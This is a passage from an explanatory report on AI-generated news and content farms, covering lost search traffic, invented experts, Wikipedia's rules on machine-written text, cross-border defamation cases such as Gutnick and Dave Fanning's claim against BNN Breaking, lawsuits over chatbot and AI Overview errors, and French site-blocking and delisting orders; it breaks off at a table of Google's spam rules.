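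Experiments show more directly that AI answers reduce clicks. GESTE's *Déploiement d'AI Overviews et AI Mode en France* (2026) cites a randomised trial by researchers at the Indian School of Business and Carnegie Mellon University, in which showing an overview cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%. The Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* told mind Media (2026) that its click rate on news queries had dropped 40% since Google switched on overviews in March 2025, though its total audience was stable. In Britain, Press Gazette's *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* reports that a study of eight publishing groups, covering 10.8 billion page views, found a sharp fall in visits from Google in the second quarter of 2025.

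None of these losses comes from a copied article. Google would still answer the same questions on its own page if the Lakeside Bulletin closed. Farms and newspapers compete most directly in Discover, where each story takes a place another could have had. Even there, the farms are only one of several pressures on publishers. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* that Google had already moved publishers' posts down in favour of posts from X and YouTube, and had begun to replace some links with its own summaries.

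Publishers were already losing advertising money before this. The Sénat attributes the weakness of original reporting to platforms that take a growing share of advertising, readers who seldom pay and the high cost of employing journalists. Traffic losses are also uneven. *NYT traffic gains 11% as only 10 of top 50 English-language news* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ten of the 50 biggest English-language news sites gained visits in October 2026. Visits to the *New York Times* rose 11%, while visits to News18 of India fell 58%. Copying alone is unlikely to explain such a wide spread.

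Google's removal of nine large sites of AI-generated content from Discover in November is a better test than any of these comparisons. If publishers released their Discover figures for the weeks before and after the removal, a jump would show how many readers the nine sites had been taking.

### Experts who may not exist

Newsrooms also spend time checking sources and contributors. In April 2025 reporters at Press Gazette found no good evidence that Barbara Santini, a supposed psychologist widely quoted in British titles, was a real person with the qualifications she claimed. In August they reported that *Wired* and *Business Insider* had published articles by a freelance, "Margaux Blanchard", who also seemed to be invented.

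*Wired* admitted that the article had skipped its usual fact-check. An editor had run the text through two AI detectors, and both classified it as human-written. The writer's reluctance to use the magazine's normal payment system was a better clue. *Business Insider* tightened its checks on contributors and later removed about 40 essays published under various names.

Such checks take little time for one contributor. A reporter can ring the university that awarded the degree or ask for a video call. But a newsroom that takes comments by e-mail from dozens of strangers a week has to check them all, and genuine experts who are busy, shy or new to the press will lose some of their chances to be quoted. This can happen without a content farm, and the impostor could be in the same country as the newsroom. The burden arises because text is easy to generate, and it would remain if every country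 had the same law.

### Wikipedia's editors

In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia allowed administrators to delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs that nobody had reviewed a chatbot's output, such as a sentence addressed to the person who typed the prompt or references to works that don't exist. That November, they adopted a guideline against using language models to write articles from scratch. In March 2026, they extended the guideline to generating or rewriting the text of existing articles, with exceptions for translation and for light copy-editing of an editor's own writing.

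Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules, so some editions act as permissive jurisdictions. They give a content farm little help, because text posted in a lax edition does not appear in the strict ones unless somebody transfers it, and it then has to meet their rules.

The public deletion log usually gives the reason for each removal, so it could be used to count the pages deleted under the August 2025 rule. The count would omit AI-generated pages that editors missed or removed on other grounds, such as advertising. Samples of new articles give a better estimate of how much AI-generated text is added. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set two detectors to each flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, then ran them on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. The detectors flagged more than 5%. The flagged articles were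 typically of lower quality, and many promoted their author's business or took one side of a dispute.

Wiki Education, an American non-profit that helps university classes to write Wikipedia articles, ran Pangram on 3,078 articles from its programmes and found 178 with signs of AI-generated text. Only 7% of the 178 had invented references, but more than two-thirds cited a real source that did not contain the information credited to it. Staff spent longer checking the sources than they would have needed to research and write the articles themselves.

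A volunteer can spot an invented reference in seconds, but checking a real one requires obtaining and reading it. This imbalance led curl to stop paying for security reports. It also makes the deletion rule less useful than it looks, because the rule works best on the mistakes that newer models make least often.

Wikipedia articles can also cite generated sites as sources. After the technology site CNET published dozens of machine-written finance articles, many of which needed corrections, Wikipedia's editors stopped treating its recent work as generally reliable. They could do so because CNET was famous and the errors were public. An editor would have to investigate an unknown site that looked like a real news outlet before judging it. Wikipedia publishes a database of its outgoing links, so Next or NewsGuard could match it against their lists of generated sites and count the citations.

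### Congestion and desertion

Commons theory helps separate these costs. Hess and Ostrom divided an information commons into ideas, the artifacts that carry them (such as books and web pages), and the facilities that store the artifacts and give people access to them (such as libraries). Unlike ideas, facilities can become congested, and somebody has to maintain them.

Ostrom had found the same two problems in irrigation systems. Farmers may take water that others need, or they may fail to help clear the canals. Limiting each farmer's share addresses the first problem but not the second. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, which applies this tradition to language models, also treats the two problems separately. Its open questions include how synthetic material affects shared databases and whether people will stop contributing because they can ask a chatbot.

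The evidence that content farms cause congestion is good where people have to review incoming material, as at curl and Wiki Education, but weaker for readers. AI-generated sites made up at least 7.5% of the Bing results that He and Govindan collected, but news readers in France spent about one minute in 90 on them.

Acrimed argues that local news is especially vulnerable because it has already lost jobs and independent titles, and national averages would hide damage there. In a town with one struggling newspaper, a few automated sites could supply half of the town's news.

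The evidence that contributors leave is strongest for Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared it with Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early chatbot was little use. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to these sites, probably because programmers asked the chatbot instead.

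Reeves, Yin and Simperl compared twelve Wikipedia language editions before and after ChatGPT's release and found no fall in edits or in the number of editors, though visits grew more slowly in languages where ChatGPT was available. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported about 8% fewer human page views than in the same months of 2024. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) attributes part of the loss of search visits to AI Overviews. At ordinary advertising rates, the lost visits would be worth between $10.8 million and $37.1 million a year. Wikipedia sells no advertising, so this figure only indicates the scale of the loss.

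Google still depends on Wikipedia's volunteers. BDM's *AI Overviews* (2026) reports that, in a test of 25,000 queries on Google France, Google's AI answers cited Wikipedia more often than all French press titles combined. People who read only the answer on Google never see Wikipedia's edit button. If a steady share of readers become editors, 8% fewer readers means 8% fewer recruits, though the shortfall may stay hidden for years while current editors carry on. So far, chatbots and AI search answers explain the known loss of readers better than content farms do, so bringing every farm under a strict law would not bring those readers back.

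### The case that the harm is small

Much of the generated text on the web is ordinary business copy, like the Louisville dog walkers' price page, and readers are no worse off if a chatbot wrote it. Forecasts have also been much too high. Bada (2026), in *L'IA envahit le web moins vite que prévu*, compares Pew's finding of one page in ten with a warning from Europol, the EU's police agency, that 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026.

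Spam and mass-produced articles are much older than ChatGPT. By 2010 companies such as Demand Media were paying freelancers a few dollars for each how-to article, choosing subjects by what people searched for. Google responded in February 2011 with a ranking change, later called Panda, that noticeably affected about 12% of American queries. Machine-written articles also reached Wikipedia long before language models. A Swedish program called Lsjbot used databases to write millions of short entries, many of them on species and places, including most of the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Wikipedia survived this, so one view is that language models make it cheaper to produce material that search engines and volunteers already know how to handle.

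The argument is stronger for search engines than for volunteer editors, because Google can adjust the ranking of billions of pages at once while Wikipedia's editors check one claim at a time. Lsjbot's entries were also easier to check than a chatbot's, because each followed a template and came from a known database.

AI writing tools also help people who work in a second language. A furniture maker in Karachi who sells to customers abroad can now publish a catalogue in good English without hiring a translator, and a scientist whose first language is Portuguese can write up results without being criticised for style. Such people tend to be the first suspected of using generated text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language examination. On average, the detectors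 wrongly labelled 61% of the essays as machine-written. Detectors have improved since, but the result is a reason to judge an article by checking its claims and its author, as Manach does.

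## Defamation cases and the choice of court

A person named in a false article can lose a job, a bank account or their reputation, even if few people read the article. That person can sue for defamation. Court files are good evidence about publishers because a claimant has to work out whom to sue and where, and a judge then writes down what the claimant found. But suing is expensive, and in one London case from July 2026 the claimant's lawyers cost more than the damages he won. Victims with less money, or with nobody to sue, mostly leave no court record.

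A claimant who picks the court whose law suits him is forum shopping, which critics call libel tourism in defamation cases. A publisher who sets up in a country because foreign judgments are hard to enforce there is engaging in regulatory arbitrage. Laws against libel tourism matter to content farms because those laws protect careless publishers as well as careful ones.

### Where a web page is published

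In 2000 the American financial weekly *Barron's* alleged that Joseph Gutnick, a Melbourne businessman, was "the biggest customer" of a convicted money launderer, according to *Gutnick v Dow Jones & Co Inc*, a case summary by the London barristers' chambers 5RB. Gutnick sued in the Australian state of Victoria, where some of the magazine's online subscribers lived. Dow Jones, which owned *Barron's*, argued that it had published the article in New Jersey, where it loaded the file onto its server.

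In *Dow Jones & Company Inc v Joseph Gutnick* (2002), the High Court of Australia unanimously dismissed Dow Jones's appeal without deciding the defamation claim itself. If Dow Jones had won, any publisher could have chosen its libel law by choosing its host. The judges reasoned that a defamatory article does its harm where people read it, so Dow Jones had published its article in Victoria. Justice Callinan wrote that a publisher active in many jurisdictions "must accept" the risk of liability in those where the publication is unlawful and does damage, in a passage reproduced in the case note *Gutnick v Dow Jones*.

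In Dow Jones v Gutnick, newspapers feared that they would have to obey every libel law in the world. Four of the judges replied that a claimant is unlikely to sue unless the judgment will be worth something, which depends partly on where the publisher has assets. Dow Jones did business in Australia, and in 2004 it settled for A$180,000 plus A$400,000 towards Gutnick's costs. The owner of the Lakeside Bulletin, who had no assets in Australia, could have ignored the letters.

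### Bin Mahfouz in London

Rachel Ehrenfeld, a New York author, accused the Saudi banker Khalid bin Mahfouz of financing terrorism in her book *Funding Evil*. The book came out in America, but people in England bought 23 copies online, and bin Mahfouz sued her in London. English law presumed the accusation was false unless she proved it true. She did not defend the claim, and in 2005 a judge ordered her to apologise, pay about $230,000 and destroy all copies, according to Reason's *Long-Arming the Libel Tourist*, an opinion column that took her side.

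Ehrenfeld asked an American court to declare the English judgment unenforceable. In *Ehrenfeld v. Bin Mahfouz*, New York's highest court ruled in December 2007 that the state's courts had no jurisdiction over Bin Mahfouz. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American group that gives journalists legal help, reported that he had not tried to collect the money and had no plans to. He posted a report of the English order on his own website, however, and could cite it whenever the allegation came up. Ehrenfeld could not appeal the judgment to an American judge or get rid of it.

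State legislators responded with a bill to let New York courts hear such a request against anyone who wins a foreign libel judgment against a New Yorker, as 5RB's *Proposed legislation to prevent enforcement of foreign libel judgments* explains. The bill became law in 2008.

### The SPEECH Act

Congress went further in 2010 with the SPEECH Act, which bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the winner can show two things. The first is that the foreign court had the kind of connection with the publisher that the US Constitution requires of American courts. The second is that the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or that an American court would also have held the publisher liable. A judgment against a host must also be consistent with Section 230.

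In 2013 a federal appeals court applied the Act to a Canadian judgment against Doug Handshoe, a Mississippi blogger. The owners of a lodge in Nova Scotia had won more than C$400,000 from him after he did not appear in court. The appeals court refused to enforce the award, because Canadian law had required him to prove that his posts were true and the owners had not shown that a Mississippi court would have found against him. A claimant who wins abroad by default may therefore have to prove the case again in America.

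The Act protects the Bulletin's owner if he keeps his money in the United States, whatever his nationality, because it covers every foreign defamation judgment brought to an American court. If he incorporates there, his company counts as a "United States person" and can ask a court to declare the judgment unenforceable before anybody tries to collect. If he defeats an attempt at enforcement, the court will normally make the other side pay his legal fees. The Act does not protect his flat or bank account at home.

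The Act helps a content farm less on the merits than it would help a newspaper. Suppose the Bulletin falsely reports that a nurse stole drugs. Under American law, a private person generally has to prove that the story was false and that the publisher was at least negligent, and an operator who posts articles without reading them will have trouble appearing careful. The nurse could therefore win in America too, though she would need an American lawyer and might not be able to afford one.

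A politician would have more trouble proving that the operator knew the article was false or was reckless about its truth, as American law requires in such cases, because an operator who never read the article had no doubts about it. American courts have long held that failing to investigate does not by itself prove recklessness, so the politician would have to persuade them that publishing a language model's output unread is reckless in itself.

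### England and the European Union

Parliament passed section 9 of England's Defamation Act 2013 in response to libel tourism. If the defendant lives outside the United Kingdom, the court can hear the case only if England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate of all the places where the statement was published. The government's notes on the Act give the example of a statement published 100,000 times in Australia and 5,000 times in England, for which Australia would be the more appropriate place to sue. Bin Mahfouz's claim, based on 23 copies in England, would probably have failed this test. Craig Wright, an Australian living in England who says he invented Bitcoin, sued Roger Ver, an investor living abroad who had called him a fraud. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the English courts could not hear the claim, because most of the readers seemed to be American.

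Section 9 doesn't help defendants who live in Britain. In October 2025, a London judge awarded £50,000 to Rashid Naseer, a former Pakistani brigadier, against Adil Raja, a former officer who had accused him of rigging an election in Pakistan. Simkins' *Ex-spymaster accused of rigging Pakistan election wins UK libel case* (2025) notes that the judge found serious harm to Naseer's reputation within the UK. Raja lives in Britain, so London was the natural place to sue him even though the dispute was about Pakistan.

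London still attracts complaints about rich claimants. Geoghegan and Corderoy (2026), in *How lawyers to the super-rich strangled Labour's Slapp bill*, report that the government dropped measures against abusive lawsuits from a courts bill in February, after lobbying by libel lawyers. They tell of Cormac Kehoe, a freelance reporter who learned on holiday in Spain that a county court in south-east London had ordered him to pay £10,000. He had not known about the claim, which concerned his investigation of a businessman's property empire. Hacked Off's *SLAPPs and the press* makes the opposite case. The group, which campaigns for victims of press abuse, objects that a private member's bill on the subject would cover any claim touching a matter of public interest, including well-founded ones. (SLAPP stands for strategic lawsuit against public participation, meaning one that a claimant brings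 to wear down a critic.)

Under EU rules, someone suing an EU-based publisher for defamation can claim for all the harm either in the publisher's country or at the claimant's own "centre of interests", which for most people is where they live. In *Bolagsupplysningen* (2017), an Estonian company complained that a Swedish trade federation had blacklisted it online. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company's centre of interests is where it does most of its business, which may not be where it has its registered office. It also held that a country's courts cannot order a page corrected or removed merely because people there can open it, since the change would apply in every country.

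A claimant can still seek damages country by country. In *Gtflix Tv* (2021), a Czech producer of adult films sued a Hungarian competitor in France over online remarks. The court held that French judges could compensate the producer for the harm it suffered in France, even if they could not order the remarks removed. In theory, a publisher in the EU could therefore face a small claim in every member state where it has readers.

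A publisher outside the EU falls under each country's own rules on jurisdiction. Rome II, the EU regulation on which law applies to civil wrongs, excludes defamation, as does the 2019 Hague convention on enforcing foreign judgments. Pathak proposes a new standard, "Rome II Plus 2", for disputes over AI-generated content. Any such standard would require governments to agree on a subject they left out of both instruments.

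The EU's 2024 directive against abusive lawsuits is the nearest European equivalent to the US SPEECH Act. Member states had to write it into national law by 7 May 2026. A defendant sued over a matter of public interest can ask the court to dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early and to make the claimant pay the costs of an abusive one. Courts must also refuse to enforce a judgment from outside the EU if they would have considered the claim manifestly unfounded or abusive had it been brought before them. The directive is narrower than the SPEECH Act, because a foreign judgment based on stricter libel law can still be enforced. A content farm that falsely accused someone of a crime could not get that person's claim dismissed as unfounded.

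Claimants don't always sue where defamation law is strictest. President Trump filed his $10 billion claim against the BBC, over a documentary about him, in Florida, where publishers have far more protection than in England. In November a federal judge let the defamation claim go ahead without ruling on its merits, but dismissed a second claim under Florida's unfair-practices law, according to the Associated Press's *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026). Trump lives in Florida, and he filed more than a year after the broadcast, when the English time limit had passed.

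### Dave Fanning and BNN Breaking

The clearest court case about a machine-written news site comes from Ireland. On 11 October 2023, Microsoft's MSN carried the headline "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct" above a photograph of Dave Fanning, a well-known radio presenter. The man on trial was someone else, whom the press could not name and the court later acquitted.

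The story came from a site called BNN Breaking. The New York Times' *The life, death and rebirth of an AI-generated news outlet* (2024) reported that BNN's staff fed other outlets' articles into a generative AI tool, which paraphrased them. At first people checked the results, but the tool was soon producing hundreds or thousands of stories a day and putting employees' names on them at random. The journalist whose name appeared on the Fanning story said it was one of these. The story was on the default home page of Microsoft's browser in Ireland for several hours.

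BNN's founder, Gurbaksh Chahal, grew up in California, later moved to Hong Kong and started the site there in 2022. Its writers worked from home in countries such as India, Pakistan, Egypt, Nigeria and Iraq, for around $1,000 a month. BNN's legal status is less clear. The Irish Examiner's *Dave Fanning sues website for using his picture in sex misconduct case* reported that it had registered as a non-governmental organisation in Hong Kong. But The Irish Times' *RTÉ's Dave Fanning initiates defamation case after his photo appeared in article* (2024) traced that description to a listing website, which Fanning's solicitor had cited as a possible reason why the companies register held no return for BNN. Fanning had an address in an office district of Hong Kong but no proof of who was legally behind BNN.

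In January 2024, a High Court judge in Dublin allowed Fanning to serve his claim at that address. The judge postponed a decision on Microsoft's American parent because he had seen no evidence that the parent had published the article separately. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary accepted that it was responsible for what readers in Ireland see on MSN, and argued that EU law protected it as an intermediary. The press does not appear to have reported a judgment or a settlement since.

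For other victims, that defence is the most important point in the case. EU law protects a host that merely stores what others supply, but the Court of Justice has denied this protection to companies whose active role gives them knowledge or control of the material. Microsoft had licensed BNN's stories and shared the advertising revenue, and told the *Times* that it used both software and human reviewers to select articles for MSN. Fanning can argue that this is closer to publishing a newspaper than to renting out a server. If he wins, victims of syndicated stories will have a rich defendant nearby, and the farm's location will matter much less.

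Hong Kong was an odd choice for somebody trying to escape libel law, because its law descends from England's and also makes the publisher prove that what he wrote is true. BNN benefited more from being far away and hard to identify than from Hong Kong's law. After Fanning sued, the site published a story accusing him of "desperate tactics".

BNN moved once, but only to another web address. It closed in April 2024, and the same operation reappeared within about a week as TrimFeed. Google had just changed its rules on unoriginal content, and BNN's stories had dropped out of Google's results. An online analyst, quoted in Pixel Envy's *BNN Breaking Was an A.I. Sham*, suggested that the new site was an attempt to get round Google's decision. That explanation fits the dates better than a response to Fanning's court claim, which he had filed three months earlier. TrimFeed closed when a reporter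 told Chahal that an article was coming.

### A smear with a London address

In October 2024, the website London Post accused Ovik Mkrtchyan, a businessman with projects in Uzbekistan, of embezzling state funds and laundering money. He sued the site's British-registered owner, 2Trom Media Group, and its sole director, Viktor Tokarev, but neither replied. In *Mktrchyan v 2Trom Media Group*, the High Court judge, Fordham (2026), awarded him £105,000 on 29 July and ordered the defendants to take the article down.

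A week later it was still online, Dinneen (2026) reported in *Russian propaganda website hit with record 'pink slime' payout at High Court*. Pink slime is a nickname for sites that look like local newspapers but carry propaganda or paid stories. The defendants owe £222,663.38 in all, including £117,663.38 in costs. A photographer, Richard Southall, had already won £335 from the same company over pictures it used without permission. Kennedy (2026) reported in *Photographer awarded compensation from news website whose owners cannot be found* that the company's registered addresses were a block of flats in Harlow, north of London, and a virtual office, and that enforcement officers could not deliver the judgment.

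The London Post's company is English, although English libel law is among the strictest anywhere. This is a good example of the prediction that an operator who can hide well at home has little reason to leave. In *The mysterious media moguls behind London's pink slime propaganda machine*, the City AM journalist Dinneen describes visiting four addresses connected with the company or with Tokarev without finding him or anyone from the company. A former senior figure told Dinneen that a separate shell company with an unrelated name now stands behind each title. On paper, the domain belongs to a privacy service.

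Dinneen found few signs that a language model had written the site's roughly 23,000 unsigned articles. Most looked like press releases that a person had handled. A model would make that filler cheaper to produce, but the valuable part of the business is the occasional paid article. In *Information wars* (Dinneen, 2026), an anonymous site operator says he "gladly" takes money from Kazakhs, Ukrainian oligarchs and gambling companies to publish stories.

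Such articles can have an effect with hardly any human readers. Dinneen suggests they are meant for the software banks use to check customers and for the AI summaries at the top of search results. The judgment includes some evidence about banks. Revolut, an online bank, began questioning one of Mkrtchyan's companies 39 days after the article appeared, and later closed its account. Fordham accepted that the article was a cause.

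Nobody was in court to dispute that. Mkrtchyan had spent three months in detention in Uzbekistan earlier that year before being released and cleared, and Russian-language sites had been attacking him since August. A bank's checks could have picked up either. The judgment also wrongly attributes a passage from Dinneen's own article, about people who doubt that Tokarev exists, to the news site Byline Times. The error is harmless, but a defendant's lawyer would probably have caught it, and an undefended judgment deserves less weight as a record of facts than a contested one.

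### What a victim can ask for

Claimants usually first have to find out who published the story. A court can order a registrar, host or advertising company to identify its customer, and an American federal court can order a company in the United States to hand over evidence for a foreign lawsuit. When the customer wants to stay anonymous, American judges often want to see a plausible claim first. In Northern Ireland, Neil and Donna Sands won their case in 2023 against the anonymous operators of Tattle Life, a gossip forum, over a long thread about them, and were awarded £300,000. The court lifted the publisher's anonymity in June 2025, according to Inforrm (2025), a media-law blog.

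An English court can also order the publisher to publish a summary of the judgment. Fordham ordered the London Post to display one among the top three stories on its home page for three months. He warned that disobedience could be contempt of court, which can be punished by prison, but a judge can't imprison a director nobody can find. Section 13 of the Defamation Act also lets a court order others to stop distributing the statement. This is more useful, because a host or platform has an address and a reputation to protect.

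A judgment can be useful to a claimant even if the defendant ignores it. Mkrtchyan can show his to the next bank that asks about the article, as bin Mahfouz could show his to anyone who had heard of Ehrenfeld's book. The remedy suits rich claimants best, since a claimant pays the whole cost of the case and may collect nothing.

### A claim from Dublin

In a hypothetical case, a teacher in Dublin reads on a content farm that a court has convicted her of theft. The farm belongs to a company in Hong Kong, which rents a server from a host in the United States. About 9,000 people in Ireland and 1,000 in America have read the story.

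| Court and defendant | Would it hear the claim? | Could she enforce the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, against the publisher | Yes, with permission to serve it in Hong Kong | On anything the company owns in the EU. Not in Hong Kong if the company never took part. In America only under the SPEECH Act |
| Ireland, against the host | Probably, if the host ignored her complaint | On the host's property in the EU, but not in America, because of Section 230 |
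| Hong Kong, against the publisher | Yes, because the company is there | Yes, if she can find its money |
| United States, against the publisher | Perhaps, for the harm among American readers | On any American assets |
| United States, against the host | No, apart from a request to identify the customer | The host would have to hand over the name |

Dublin is the most natural court for the claimant, but its judgment would be the hardest to enforce in Hong Kong. The two jurisdictions have no treaty on enforcing judgments, so she would have to rely on the common law. Hong Kong courts would then recognise the Irish judgment only if the company was present in Ireland or submitted to the Irish court. The Irish court's permission to serve papers abroad is not enough. The company therefore does best to ignore the Irish case.

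The claimant would do better to sue in Hong Kong, but the costs explain why few people would. Suppose that a claim costs €60,000 in Dublin and €90,000 in Hong Kong, that the award is €60,000, and that a winner who collects also recovers two-thirds of her costs. If her chance of collecting is 5% in Dublin and 50% in Hong Kong, she can expect to get back €5,000 in Dublin and €60,000 in Hong Kong. She would lose €55,000 on average in Dublin and €30,000 in Hong Kong, so she will sue only if clearing her name is worth more than €30,000 to her.

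Two changes to the facts would help her more than any change in defamation law. If an advertising company in Dublin owed the farm money, an Irish court could order it to pay her instead. If a large company with an Irish office had republished the story, as Microsoft did with Fanning's, she would have a defendant with too much to lose by ignoring the court.

### When the search engine or chatbot makes the statement

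AI companies are easy to find and rich, and they are now being sued for defamation themselves. In the leading American case, a journalist asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 the judge ruled for the company without a trial. The judge found that the journalist had not taken the accusation as fact, because he had seen warnings about errors and soon established that it was false. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

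Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger set of facts. People who searched for the company saw a false statement in Google's AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says customers cancelled contracts because of this, and it is claiming at least $110 million. It sued in state court in 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court. The case had not reached trial by the end of that year. Other claims end without a ruling. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over false statements by its chatbot, and they settled that August.

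A Munich court issued a temporary injunction on 28 May 2026 (case 26 O 869/26) that treated false AI overviews about two German publishers as Google's own statements. The ruling came in emergency proceedings and sets no national precedent, and the circulating text is a transcript from outside the court, according to *Why One AI Search Page Has Drawn Both a German Court and a Regulator*. In July, Germany's media regulators took a similar view of AI answers when they applied media law to Google and Perplexity for the first time. Google plans to contest it.

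The Georgia and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to. In the Georgia case, only one reader saw the statement and he didn't believe it, while Google showed its overviews to the public. The German publishers also wanted a court order to stop the statements more than they wanted money. No American court has settled the harder question of whether Section 230 covers AI search answers that a company's own model composes from other people's pages.

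The answer will matter to people in Mkrtchyan's position. If a paid smear on an untraceable site appears in an AI Overview, a victim in Munich can ask the local court to order Google to stop repeating it, and Google has strong reason to comply, while an American victim might be able to sue only the content farm that published it.

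## What happened when courts, search engines and advertisers acted

The Munich injunction against Google works whether or not the page's operator can be found. Other courts have acted against websites through the companies that bring them readers, and Google and some advertisers have acted on their own. The dates of these actions allow a rough test of operators' motives. If operators chose their country for its law, they should move when a court or government there acts against them. If they mainly want traffic, they should change their web address, change what they publish or give up.

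### The block on News DayFR

The site news.dayfr.com, known as News DayFR, had been online since 2021. It copied articles from French newspapers, changed them slightly with AI and republished up to 6,000 a day, according to TorrentFreak's *AI-Powered News Piracy Site Blocked By ISPs After Court Sides With Publishers*. Manach once showed its home page to a class of journalists, and one of them found an article there that he had published half an hour earlier.

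The site had no legal notice, and its domain record did not name the owner. The court described Cloudflare as the host, though the company may only have delivered the pages.

On 11 February 2025 about forty news outlets went to court to make France's main internet providers block the site. They relied on copyright law, which lets a French court give orders to any company that can help stop an infringement, even one that has done nothing wrong. The providers put up little resistance, though Free asked for a twelve-month limit and SFR questioned whether a block was strictly necessary.

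On 7 May the court gave the providers 15 days from receiving the judgment to block the site for 18 months, at their own expense. *Judicial Blocking of the "news.dayfr.com" Website* (2025), by the French law firm DDG, calls the ruling a first in France. The court gave no weight to the slight rewording of the articles. It accepted the operator's secrecy as evidence that suing him would be difficult, which helped the publishers.

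Internet providers often block a site through the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a site's name into the numerical address of a server. When a subscriber's browser looks up the name, the provider's directory doesn't return the site's address. The site stays online, and the subscriber can still reach it through another company's directory or a virtual private network (VPN), which makes the connection seem to come from somewhere else.

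Soon after the judgment, TorrentFreak found that the articles listed in the publishers' application had gone and that a new address, euro.dayfr.com, was working. The new address may not have helped much, because providers that block all of dayfr.com also block euro.dayfr.com, though it stays open through any provider that blocks only news.dayfr.com. The order did not bind search engines, so Google could keep listing the site. Nobody seems to have published a record of the site's visitors or addresses since then. The block will lapse around the end of 2026 unless a court renews it.

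Nothing in the case suggests that the operator changed countries. TorrentFreak noticed that News DayFR ran on Mubashier, a publishing system apparently from the Middle East that many similar sites also use. Some of those sites were on servers in Germany and France, and a site that republishes French newspapers from a French server is not using foreign hosting to escape French law.

The publishers waited 85 days for their judgment. If the site earned €100 a day (an invented figure), it took in €8,500 in that time, and the owner could have started again the next day on a new domain, which costs about €10. But a new domain has no standing with Google, so a block mainly sets him back by the time he needs to rebuild that standing.

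### Orders that follow a site to a new address

If News DayFR changes its domain, the publishers have to go back to court. A Paris order of 18 December 2025 avoids that problem for a different site, watchpeopledie.tv, which hosts violent videos and has nothing to do with AI. Arcom, the French media regulator, had asked providers to block it. *ARCOM obtains the blocking of access to the watchpeopledie website from France* (Blocman, 2026) reports that the site named nobody as responsible and did not react to Arcom's notices, and that its foreign host did not answer the French authorities. The block lasts as long as the illegal content stays up. If a copy appears at another address, the police cybercrime office can ask the providers to block that too.

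Sports broadcasters already had a similar arrangement. The organisers of the Roland-Garros tennis tournament could report newly found illegal streams to Arcom while their order was in force, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

Courts are also closing off ways to get around site blocks. In July 2026 the Paris court ordered several VPN companies and public DNS services to block a list of domains for users in France. CyberGhost and ExpressVPN contested the orders and lost.

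A content farm that invents its stories would be harder to block than one that copies them. Newspapers would have no copyright claim against it, so a claimant would have to rely on the law Arcom used, which lets a judge order measures against harm from online content. In Arcom's case, the court stressed that the videos contributed nothing to public debate. A site like the Lakeside Bulletin mixes false stories with weather, football results and council meetings, and its lawyer could argue that a block would suppress all of it.

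The same court was cautious the next day with two companies that do a lot of lawful business. The state had asked it to provisionally block Kick, a video-streaming platform, and Shein, an online shop, under the same law (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2025, press release). The court refused to block Shein because it found the measure disproportionate.

### Delisting at home and worldwide

The newspapers could also have asked for an order against search engines. In December 2023 the Paris court ordered Google and Microsoft to delist sites that showed Canal Plus's sports matches illegally. Delisting should hurt a content farm like the Bulletin more than a pirate sports channel, because fans will look for a missing channel, but few people would notice that the Bulletin was missing from the results.

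An order that covers only searches made in France doesn't affect the site's readers elsewhere. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a regulator could order removal worldwide. Europeans have a right to have certain search results about themselves removed, and CNIL, the French data protection authority, had told Google to remove such results from every version of its search engine. CNIL fined Google €100,000 when it refused.

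The court noted that many countries have no right to delisting, and that others balance privacy against access to information differently. It held that EU law requires delisting across the EU, with measures that at least seriously discourage people there from finding the results on a foreign version of the search engine. EU law neither requires nor prohibits worldwide delisting, so a national authority may order it after weighing the interests involved. France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in 2020 because CNIL had demanded worldwide delisting without weighing those interests and without a French law that allowed it.

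Canada's Supreme Court had already upheld a worldwide delisting order against Google, by seven votes to two, in *Google v Equustek* (2017). Equustek, a small networking equipment maker in British Columbia, accused its distributor Datalink of passing off Equustek's products as its own and using its trade secrets to make a competing product. After Equustek sued, Datalink left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from its Canadian site, but Datalink moved the material to new pages. A judge then ordered Google to delist Datalink's sites everywhere.

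Google went to a federal court in California, which ruled in November 2017 that Section 230 protected the company and that Equustek could not enforce the Canadian order in the United States. A judge in British Columbia nevertheless left the order in place, reasoning that Google could delist the sites without breaking American law.

Datalink is a better example of fleeing the law than any content farm discussed so far, because it disappeared after a lawsuit and kept its customers. But it sold devices and had a local competitor willing to pay for years of litigation, while machine-written news sites rarely have readers who would fund a case like that.

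Enforcing a labelling or disinformation rule mostly doesn't require a worldwide delisting order. If the Bulletin's French readers all search from France, delisting it there keeps it out of search results for every reader French law is meant to protect. Worldwide delisting matters more to someone like Dave Fanning, because a false story can damage his reputation in several countries at once.

### Google's own rules

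Google can remove a site from its results everywhere without asking a court. In early 2024, 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* found that Google News was promoting machine-written copies of other outlets' stories, and reported that Google did not focus on whether a person or a machine had written an article. The three new spam rules Google announced that March did not change this.

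| Rule | What Google forbids | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled content abuse | Producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings | March 2024 |
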